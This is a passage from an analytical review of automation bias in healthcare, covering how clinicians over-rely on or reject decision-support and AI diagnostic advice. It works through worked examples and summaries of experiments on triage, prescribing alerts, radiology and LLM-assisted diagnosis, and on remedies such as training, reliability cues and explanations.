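The two triage methods have equal miss rates, but the systematic one leaves nearly three times as many emergencies unrecognised. The defences are again dependent, here because of the patients' symptoms rather than any loss of attention. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this dependence for several algorithms that judge the same people. It divides the observed rate at which all of them fail the same person by the rate expected by chance. The same ratio can be applied to a triage method and a doctor. The doctor in this example would miss 250 of the 1,000 emergencies if seeing them all, and by chance triage would also miss a tenth of those, or 25. The ratio is 1 for the scattered errors and 2.8 for the systematic ones.

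Later staff have trouble catching systematic errors partly because the symptoms that mislead the tool can mislead them too, and the tool's output may give them no reason for doubt. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) found that chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies and gave a high confidence rating every time. In these cases, the chatbots had often recognised severe deterioration but justified a less urgent ranking by the absence of a textbook sign, such as active suicidal intent or current violence. A hurried clinician might find that reasoning convincing.

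Repeat visits do not help much either. If the patient goes home and returns the next day with the same symptoms, software with fixed rules will give the same low ranking, whereas a different nurse might judge the case differently. (Nurses' errors are not purely scattered, of course, since nurses learn from similar textbooks and see similar patients.)

But systematic errors are easier to correct than scattered ones once somebody has found the pattern. Suppose 600 of the 20,000 patients have the unusual symptoms, including the 100 with emergencies. A new rule that flags all 600 would find every emergency that the systematic method missed and over-triage at most 500 more people, or five for each emergency found. Lowering the threshold in the earlier example over-triaged about 63 more people for each emergency found. The rule does better because it adds information about which patients the tool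 gets wrong, which in effect makes the tool better. Scattered errors have no common feature to write a rule about, so reducing them usually takes a more general change that uses more resources, such as spending more time with each patient.

The pattern is hard to find because an individual nurse might see only one or two of these patients in a year and never learn what happened to them. To find it, the hospital would have to compare triage levels with later diagnoses and sort the misses by symptom. Software makes this more worthwhile, because hospitals that use the same tool probably have the same gap and can pool their records.

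### When a tool reduces total harm

A triage tool can reduce harm without reducing total waiting time, because a minute of delay hurts some patients more than others. If reading times are equal and each patient's harm per minute is constant, reordering the queue helps when two requirements are met. The tool must be more likely to flag patients with the condition than those without it (95% against 11% in the radiology example). A minute of waiting must also do more harm to patients with the condition than to everyone else, on average, including those with other emergencies. In the example, the 100 patients with the condition wait about 60 fewer hours in total and the other 900 wait about 60 hours more, so the benefit depends entirely on that difference in harm.

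The benefit of reordering must also exceed any harm from extra work. The additional minute per scan would offset much of that benefit, because an unflagged patient would then wait about 100 minutes instead of the original 40.

A tool's errors should be counted after staff have had a chance to correct them, then compared with the errors of nurses working alone. Let *M* again be the harm from a miss and *F* the harm from a false alarm, with *F* now including the delay to other patients. If the tool prevents *m* misses and adds *f* over-triaged patients, it reduces harm when *m* × *M* is greater than *f* × *F*. Both *m* and *F* depend on the department. *F* rises as the department fills up, and *m* can be negative if the hospital removes a later check because it trusts the tool. Suppose nurses working alone miss 8 emergencies in 1,000 patients, and a second assessment an hour later catches 4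 of them. If the hospital adopts a tool that misses 5 and drops the second assessment to pay for it, 5 emergencies go unrecognised instead of 4, even though the tool misses fewer than the nurses did at the first assessment.

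## Experiments on over-reliance on decision support

The queue models assumed that staff follow every ranking exactly. Experiments measure how often people actually follow a tool's advice, usually by giving them some advice that the experimenters know is wrong, along with access to evidence that contradicts it.

### The engine fire in the simulator

In one of the best-known early experiments, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared flight simulator crews who dealt with an engine shutdown using a paper checklist, one of two electronic checklists, or memory, as reported in *Electronic Checklists*. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who received this advice, 75% followed it despite contrary indications in the cockpit, while 25%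 of those with a paper checklist made the same error.

The more automated checklist encouraged crews to read the state of the aircraft from the checklist instead of from the aircraft's own systems. Mosier and colleagues concluded that this discourages people from gathering information before they act, and that asking crews to perform steps from memory has the same effect.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes another trial, in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false message on the cockpit's alerting display. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

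Jovchevski and colleagues define weak automation bias as following a tool without consulting the evidence against it, and strong automation bias as following the tool despite knowing of that evidence. The pilots' answers show that they knew the rule about fires, but don't show whether they had looked at the other instruments.

Even early research found that automated aids had benefits as well as harms. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a NASA-funded study, compared performance on the same events with and without an automated aid. People missed events because they had the aid, which rules out general carelessness. But on events where the aid made no error, people who had it did modestly better than those who didn't.

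### Medical students and a faulty prescribing system

In *Automation bias* (2012), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies. Among those they could pool, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms, so a clinician who would make 20 errors in 100 cases unaided would make about 25 with wrong advice. This average covers very different tasks, so it is a poor guide to any particular tool, and it excludes the effect of correct advice.

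Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both omission and commission errors. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each scenario listed three or eight drugs, one of which was always dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

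Every student completed three scenarios without support, three with correct support and three with incorrect support. Correct support raised an alert only for the dangerous drug. Incorrect support missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alert for a safe one. The experimenters told the students that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect" and that they should always double-check them in the built-in drug reference, which they could open directly from the alert. If the two disagreed, the students were to believe the reference.

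| Share of scenarios | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student wrongly withheld a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct support prevented most of the missed errors. With incorrect support, students did considerably worse than with none, even though they had the same patient histories and drug reference. Lyell and colleagues report a 28.7% increase in missed errors, but that is a difference in percentage points. The relative increase is 58%, more than twice the pooled figure from Goddard and colleagues.

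The students also rejected some good advice. Those who overrode a correct alert often said that the patient already took the drug regularly or needed it for their condition. Those who overrode a false alert more often cited the drug reference. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, a 2019 follow-up by Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, found that students made more errors when they checked alerts less. Part of that relationship could reflect differences between students, because a careless student might both check less and prescribe worse.

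Neither interruptions nor complexity measurably increased over-reliance. The complex scenarios had 17 pieces of information instead of six, and in some simple ones the system interrupted the student with a dose calculation. These results are only weak evidence against the prediction that people rely more on automation when they are busy. Students working without support missed the dangerous drug about as often in simple scenarios as in complex ones, so the extra information probably did not make the task much harder. After an interruption, the screen still showed students' half-finished orders, which helped them resume.

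### How often the tool must be right

The figures from Lyell and colleagues make it possible to estimate how accurate a prescribing tool must be to do more good than harm. Let *p* be the share of scenarios in which its support is correct. The share of dangerous drugs that students miss is then

8.3*p* + 77.8(1 − *p*)

When *p* is 28.7 / 69.5, or about 41%, this equals the 49.1% they miss without support. For safe drugs wrongly withheld, the same calculation gives 56.9 / 59.0, or about 96%. A tool that is right in 80% of scenarios is therefore well above the first break-even point and well below the second.

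| Tool is right in | Dangerous drugs missed | Safe drugs wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|
| (No tool) | 49% | 7% |
| 50% of scenarios | 43% | 35% |
| 80% | 22% | 17% |
| 90% | 15% | 11% |
| 99% | 9% | 6% |

At 80%, students miss 27 fewer dangerous drugs per 100 scenarios and withhold about ten more safe ones. They make fewer errors in total, but their errors also shift from giving patients drugs that could injure them to denying them drugs they need. This change reduces harm unless withholding a safe drug is more than about 2.8 times as harmful as giving a dangerous one. Most clinicians would probably accept this trade-off, given how severe the planted errors were.

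They might be less willing on an ordinary ward, where most orders contain no dangerous drug. Suppose only one scenario in ten contains one, and the tool still raises a false alert in one in five. Per 100 scenarios, the tool reduces missed dangerous drugs from 4.9 to 2.2 but increases wrongly withheld drugs from 7.4 to 17.1. Total errors rise from about 12 to 19, and the tool reduces harm only if missing a dangerous drug is at least 3.6 times as harmful as wrongly withholding a drug.

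These estimates assume that students would behave the same way whatever the value of *p*, but they might well trust a better tool more and catch fewer of its errors. However, even if every student followed every piece of incorrect support, the break-even points would rise only to about 56% for missed dangers and 98% for withheld drugs. The bigger weakness is that a real system can miss a danger without also raising a false alert. A hospital would need to know the two failure rates separately because the break-even points are so far apart.

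### Experience and training

Students may be unusually easy to mislead, so researchers have also tested qualified clinicians. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they presented as an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this experiment among the main evidence on automation bias.

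| Radiologists' experience | Images classified correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists from wrong suggestions. The figures do not measure how much those suggestions reduced accuracy, because nobody read the images without suggestions. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, radiologists would have misclassified some of them anyway.

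*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) supplies the missing comparison for a different task. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with software that marked suspected aneurysms (bulges in an artery) and once without. Some marks falsely pointed to harmless features, such as an artery that splits and rejoins. On the scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without the software but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, while for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. With 30 readings in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect on the very experienced readers.

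Experience helps less in some other settings. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier and others in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. The likely reason for the difference is that an expert radiologist can see that a mark is false, whereas experience does not help a pilot with an instrument that nobody is looking at.

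Knowledge of the task may matter more than seniority. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 GPs assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. Correct output raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but only 10% of the GPs correctly disagreed with the tool when it was wrong. Those who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting incorrect diagnoses.

In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians had received 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output, and they could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate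 errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians who received the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. But only three of the six cases in the flawed set contained errors. If physicians in that group matched the other group on the error-free cases, they averaged about 62% on the flawed ones. The same calculation for their first choice of diagnosis also gives about 62%, so they probably chose correctly in roughly three out of five cases even with misleading advice.

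The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from over-reliance. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. It also cannot show whether the flawed set left them worse off than having no model, because all of them could consult the model.

### Bad advice from a colleague

The diagnosis researchers Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that bad information from a colleague would mislead participants just as bad advice from decision support does. If so, the experiments measure how people respond to bad advice in general, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for the effect.

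In 2021, Gaube and colleagues showed physicians chest X-rays with written advice. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but some of it was labelled as the output of an AI system. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy whichever label it carried, even though radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI. According to *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), substantial groups of both radiologists and less specialised physicians in that experiment repeatedly followed wrong advice. The 2026 study was a small pilot, mostly with nurses. On average, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones, but they still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

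The objection looks sound for advice on a single case, but it fits errors of omission less well. When prescribing software raises no alert, the doctor can reasonably assume that it has checked the order and found nothing wrong, whereas a doctor usually assumes that a colleague who says nothing about a prescription has not looked at it. The nearest human equivalent to the software is a pharmacist who reviews every order, so an experiment comparing a pharmacist who raises no concern with software that raises no alert would be a fairer test than one with labelled advice.

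The harm to patients may also differ even if the psychology is the same, because a mistake in software affects everyone who uses it, while a colleague's mistaken belief misleads only the few people who ask for an opinion.

Another objection to these experiments is that clinicians might have made the same errors without advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) is useful here because the system made its own errors rather than ones planted by experimenters. Physicians interviewed simulated patients and saw the system's suggested diagnosis in some consultations but not in others, where it ran in the background.

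The system was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations where physicians could see its suggestion, and they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of those (56.9%). In the other 120 consultations, where the suggestion was hidden, the system was wrong in 47, and physicians still gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of those (40.4%). Seeing the suggestion may therefore account for only about 16 of those 56.9 percentage points. The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.09), and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a large one.

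Those 19 consultations are an example of dependent checks, because the physicians made the same mistakes as the system without seeing its output. An audit that counted every shared mistake as blind trust would overestimate over-reliance.

### Physicians who trusted a useless classification

In most of these experiments, participants never learn whether the advice was right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians immediate feedback, but most still did not correct a worthless system. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each decided whether to give an experimental drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and saw right after each decision whether the patient recovered. An "AI" had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless because both groups recovered at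 the same rate.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The second experiment had 118 physicians and a drug that did nothing, so 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Label | Patients who received the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
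|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

With the effective drug, the label led to fewer recoveries. Each physician in the low-sensitivity group treated about ten fewer patients than those in the other group, and each untreated patient's chance of recovery was 50 percentage points lower, which works out to about five fewer recoveries among 30 patients.

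Physicians who trusted the label also saw less evidence against it. A physician who gave the effective drug to 89% of the high-sensitivity group left only about three of those patients untreated, too few to judge how well people do without it. In the second experiment's low-sensitivity group, however, physicians saw enough untreated patients to make the comparison. The average physician there treated about 11 patients, of whom about 8 recovered, and left 19 untreated, of whom about 13 recovered. The two recovery rates were the same, yet physicians gave the drug an average rating of 47.

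In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes toward AI nor how reliable they considered this system predicted how often they gave the drug.

Vinas and colleagues offer a more charitable interpretation. Doctors are trained to follow validated classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and the instructions did not specify whether this one had been validated. Following it might have been sensible, since a real validation study would cover many more than 60 patients. This defence works better for the treatment decisions than for the ratings, because a physician could reasonably keep using the label while noticing that the drug had made no visible difference.

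The results also give some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Vinas and colleagues had run the task in 2025 with members of the public, without describing the classification as AI, and found the same pattern. The comparison is loose because the two studies differed in both participants and label, but it suggests that people may defer to an official-looking category wherever it comes from.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

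Clinicians also make errors by rejecting correct advice. Researchers can count both these errors and errors from following wrong advice by recording clinicians' decisions before and after the advice.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) compared clinicians' diagnoses of ear images before and after they saw the software's diagnosis. In 499 of 1,300 assessments, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the software's. Clinicians accepted the software's diagnosis in 395 of these cases and were correct in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were correct in only 33. Following the software would have corrected many of the remaining 71 diagnoses, though perhaps not all, since the software could also have been wrong.

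Overall, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the software's diagnosis and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. At most 13 of those 46 could have resulted from following bad advice. In the other 33, the clinician changed a correct diagnosis that the software had agreed with.

Otology professors accepted 66% of the suggestions they initially disagreed with, compared with 80% for junior residents. When they rejected a suggestion, professors were right in 11 of 26 cases and juniors in only 8 of 48, so the doctors with the least knowledge were wrong most often when they overruled the software. The mammogram experiment raised the opposite concern, that inexperienced staff follow bad advice. Both can be true, because inexperienced people have trouble telling good advice from bad.

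Some groups of clinicians are not inclined to defer to AI advice. The 2026 pilot with nurses cites a study by Küper and colleagues in which dermatologists relied more on correct AI advice than on incorrect advice but made little use of either. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, while those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have rejected its correct answers or may not have asked it the right questions.

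Rejecting advice from newer systems could do much more harm than rejecting advice from older ones. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) presents results for MAI-DxO, which works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

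The physicians on the hard cases were working outside their usual role. Park (박, 2026), reporting for the Korean news site iNews24, cites the technology site TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle such patients. Park also reports that Boston's Beth Israel Deaconess hospital has begun a study with real patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Still, the difference is large on the emergency cases, which are much closer to generalists' ordinary work.

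A gap this large limits how much a doctor's review can improve the results. Of 100 hard cases, the system would get 83 right and 17 wrong. If a doctor reviews every answer and mistakenly overrules 10% of the correct ones, that adds about 8 errors. To offset them, the doctor must notice about 8 of the 17 wrong answers, nearly half, and replace each with the right diagnosis. Doctors in the study correctly diagnosed only 36% of all the hard cases, and the 17 that the system got wrong are probably no easier for people.

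According to Medical Economics, an essay in *JAMA* in August 2026 cited evidence that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. This may not hold at the bedside, where the doctor can see things that the system lacks, whereas in a simulated case both draw on the same written record.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to show when decision support is useful to clinicians. The ear study illustrates part of the problem. An acceptance rate of 79% could be much too high for one tool and too low for another, and judging it requires knowing how often the tool is right when it disagrees with its users.

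### Planted errors and real ones

Experimenters need many examples of wrong advice, so they make their tools much less accurate than most hospitals would tolerate. Support was wrong in half of the supported scenarios in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in 12 of 40 images in that by Dratsch and colleagues, and in three of six cases for the physicians given erroneous advice by Qazi and colleagues. Overall accuracy in such experiments is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in routine practice. In the Dratsch experiment, the least experienced radiologists classified about 62% of mammograms correctly and the most experienced about 71%. If the tool had been wrong in only 5% of images, and each group's accuracy with correct and with incorrect advice had stayed the same, the figures would have been about 77% and 80%.

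But if the theories of complacency are right, radiologists would check a better tool less carefully, and a tool that is wrong almost a third of the time may make them more cautious. The experiments could therefore underestimate how often clinicians follow a reliable tool's rare mistakes, even though they show clinicians more mistakes than such a tool would make.

Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than natural ones. Lyell and colleagues chose unambiguously dangerous drugs so that the right answer would be indisputable, and participants could resolve any doubt by checking the drug reference. Real software is more likely to fail on patients with unusual symptoms or records. In those cases, the evidence against the software's advice is weaker, and clinicians are also more likely to be wrong on their own. The simulated consultations, in which the system made its own errors, are a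 better guide to such cases.

Written cases leave out some of the information that clinicians would use to catch errors. In the study by Qazi and colleagues, physicians could not examine the patients or return an hour later to see whether they had improved. But they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and no other patients waiting. It is hard to know which difference matters more.

Mistakes also had no consequences in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues. They asked students to take as much care as they would with a real patient, but the students knew that they could not hurt anyone, and they received two cinema vouchers and a certificate whatever they prescribed. Fear of harming a patient might make a doctor check more. It could also make the doctor more willing to follow a false alert, because ignoring a warning that turns out to be true is difficult to explain afterwards. Lyell and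 colleagues therefore decline to estimate how common automation bias is in working hospitals.

The experiments also end at the decision, whereas a pharmacist and a nurse may still check a real prescription. Students missed 277 dangerous orders when the support was incorrect, and how many of these would have reached a patient depends on whether the later checks miss the same errors as the software.

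Trials with real patients avoid most of these problems but lack the precision of planted errors. Sánchez describes one in which 685 people had a colonoscopy, some with software that marked possible growths on the screen. Doctors using the software found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. That result includes all the good and bad effects of the marks on detection. The trial could not measure how many growths doctors overlooked because the software had not marked them, since nobody knows where those growths were.

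## Experiments on ways to reduce over-reliance

A good remedy for over-reliance makes clinicians better at telling right advice from wrong, which psychologists call discrimination. Switching a tool off would end over-reliance on it, but the hospital would also lose the tool's correct advice. Some remedies only make clinicians doubt all advice, or trust all of it more, and researchers running a trial can easily mistake either change for an improvement.

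### Discrimination and general doubt

In an invented example, doctors receive 100 recommendations. To keep the sums simple, we assume that doctors who reject wrong advice always find the right answer, and that those who reject correct advice always get the case wrong.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions if half the advice is wrong | Correct decisions if a tenth is wrong |
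|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90% | 60% | 65 | 85 |
| More doubt about all advice | 80% | 40% | 70 | 78 |
| More trust in all advice | 95% | 75% | 60 | 88 |
| Better discrimination | 90% | 40% | 75 | 87 |

Doctors who become more doubtful first reject the advice that seemed weakest to them, which includes a larger share of the wrong advice than of the right advice. For example, in a trial where half the advice is wrong, this might raise their correct decisions from 65 to 70 in 100, so the remedy appears to work. On a ward where a tenth of the advice is wrong, the same doubt would lower their correct decisions from 85 to 78. General doubt trades one kind of error for the other, as changing the threshold of a triage tool does. Only getting better at telling right advice from wrong helps in both settings. To detect that improvement, researchers have to report how often people accept right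 advice and wrong advice separately, and many do not.

### Warnings and training

Telling people that a tool can fail does little by itself to reduce over-reliance. Lyell and colleagues told students to double-check, but the students still followed many false alerts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

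That conclusion seems too broad for training in which people experience real automation failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it worked perfectly for half of them, but for the others it gave no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenters gave feedback to make sure the students knew about these failures.

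In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those whose training had included faults the aid missed. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% and 18% overlooked it. By then the first group had also experienced a failure, and that single experience seems to have reduced their over-reliance when the warning had not.

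The benefit was limited to the kind of failure the students had already experienced. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had experienced false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. Training for a prescribing system would therefore need to include both missing alerts and false ones.

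Students who had seen the aid miss faults looked up about a third more readings while it was silent. Extra checking can help people tell whether the silence is justified, but it takes attention from other tasks. It also doesn't always prevent errors, since about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. The experiment had usable data from only 23 participants. It also tested them on the day of their training, so it cannot show how long the effect lasts.

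### Cues about reliability

A cue shown with each recommendation might help more than a general warning, because it can show clinicians which recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with training in AI to diagnose six written cases with or without such cues. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

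The physicians in the treatment group saw two cues: a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions, and a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. According to the trial registration from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, orange that it was above that figure but below 100%, and green that all three models were completely confident.

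Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, but the published summary gives only one score for all six cases. Since half the recommendations were wrong, some of the gain could have come from physicians doubting every recommendation more, as in the invented example. The stated accuracy figure is more likely than the traffic light to have caused this general doubt because it applies equally to every recommendation. Only the traffic light could help physicians identify which recommendations to doubt. The trial cannot separate the two effects because everyone in the treatment group saw both cues.

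The traffic light can also be wrong. Suppose the stated accuracy is 90% and the three models are on average 85% confident in a correct but unusual diagnosis. The light would turn red, and some doctors would reject the correct advice. A green or orange light on wrong advice is more dangerous, because it gives doctors a reason to stop checking.

In another invented example, doctors accept 60 of 100 wrong recommendations without the traffic light. With it, they accept 30% of the wrong recommendations marked red and 75% of the rest. If the light marks 80 of the 100 red, they accept 39 instead of 60. If it marks only 20 red, they accept 66, which is worse than having no light. At these rates, the light reduces the number of wrong recommendations accepted only if it marks more than a third of them red.

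Whether it would catch that many in practice depends on how independent the models are. Like clinicians, they probably detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, which tend to come from cases that are hard for all of them. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the same model ChatGPT was using, so these are dependent checks in which software replaces the second clinician.

### Explanations

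For people with little medical knowledge, an explanation mostly makes advice more persuasive, although many designers expect it to help people judge the advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) asked 623 laypeople to decide whether moles were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 images with and without advice from an AI model that was correct on ten of them. Some participants saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap of the relevant areas, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

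With the written explanation, laypeople's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the model was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With the prediction alone, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. The explanation therefore increased trust in the model's advice whether or not it was correct. Because the model was usually right, the explanation still produced a larger net gain than the prediction alone, 7.7 points compared with 4.8. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate model, adding the explanation would improve accuracy only if the model was right more than about 58% of the time.

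Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found the same pattern among 257 medical students choosing drugs for written cases. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the net gain was about 3.3 points. The harm from explanations was greater when the AI displayed its uncertainty, such as "70% drug B, 30% drug A", than when it gave a single recommendation (6.6 points versus 3.1). Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found in a trial with 111 novice medical students that misleading explanations reduced accuracy while correct ones gave no significant benefit.

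Qualified doctors seem to be less easily misled, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the skin disease shown in a photograph. AI advice raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice did almost no measurable harm. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes this as resilience to the AI's mistakes. However, the physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time without advice, so they could have followed every wrong suggestion and still scored about as badly as before. A more helpful comparison is with medical students, who deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did on the same task. Written explanations also made the physicians' confidence match their accuracy better, but did not significantly change accuracy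 compared with the prediction alone.

The form of an AI's explanation may matter as much as the reader's knowledge. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. A control group worked without AI, while the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms. The acceptance figures in the table cover cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right or both wrong.

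| | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 90% | 31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 65% | 88% | 80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors find errors in the advice. Radiologists who saw it did follow wrong advice less often than those who saw a list of five diagnoses, which may have made them feel that the list covered every possibility. But they followed wrong advice just as often as those who saw a brief answer. Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was more accurate when asked to reason in steps. The gain remained after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the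 advice. It disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were right or all were wrong, although this excluded the cases where the form mattered most. The acceptance rates for wrong advice are rough, because GPT-4 got only four of the 20 cases wrong when it reasoned in steps.

A mammography study provides better evidence that an explanation can help people distinguish correct AI advice from incorrect advice. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations without AI, then with it, then with AI and heatmaps, leaving at least a month between readings. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the recommendations before making their own decisions, they followed the altered ones 36.1% of the time without heatmaps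 and 17.8% with them. On the unaltered cases, accuracy was 90.1% with heatmaps and 86.2% without any AI, so the radiologists were not simply ignoring the AI when they had heatmaps.

Two features of the design favour the heatmaps. Readers always saw them last, after reading the same images twice. Also, if the maps still showed what had led the AI to its original recommendation, they would have conflicted with the altered recommendation and revealed the error. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap may instead highlight the area that caused it.

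These results may reflect a pattern that *AI Watchdog* (2026) draws from five earlier experiments with 731 people. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. A radiologist can look at the area a heatmap highlights and see whether anything is there, but a layperson who reads that a mole has an irregular border can't easily tell whether it is irregular enough to matter.

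### Who goes first

Clinicians who answer before seeing the tool's answer have to think about the patient first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this order with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. In one group, the physicians saw the AI's diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. In the other, they answered first and then gave their answers to the AI. The AI then compared their answers with its own, listed the disagreements and criticised each diagnosis, and the physicians could discuss the case with it before giving a final answer.

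Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% for answers they had given without AI. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. Physicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which most affect the patient, when the AI answered first. The AI alone averaged 87%, so answering first may have led some physicians to keep a worse answer.

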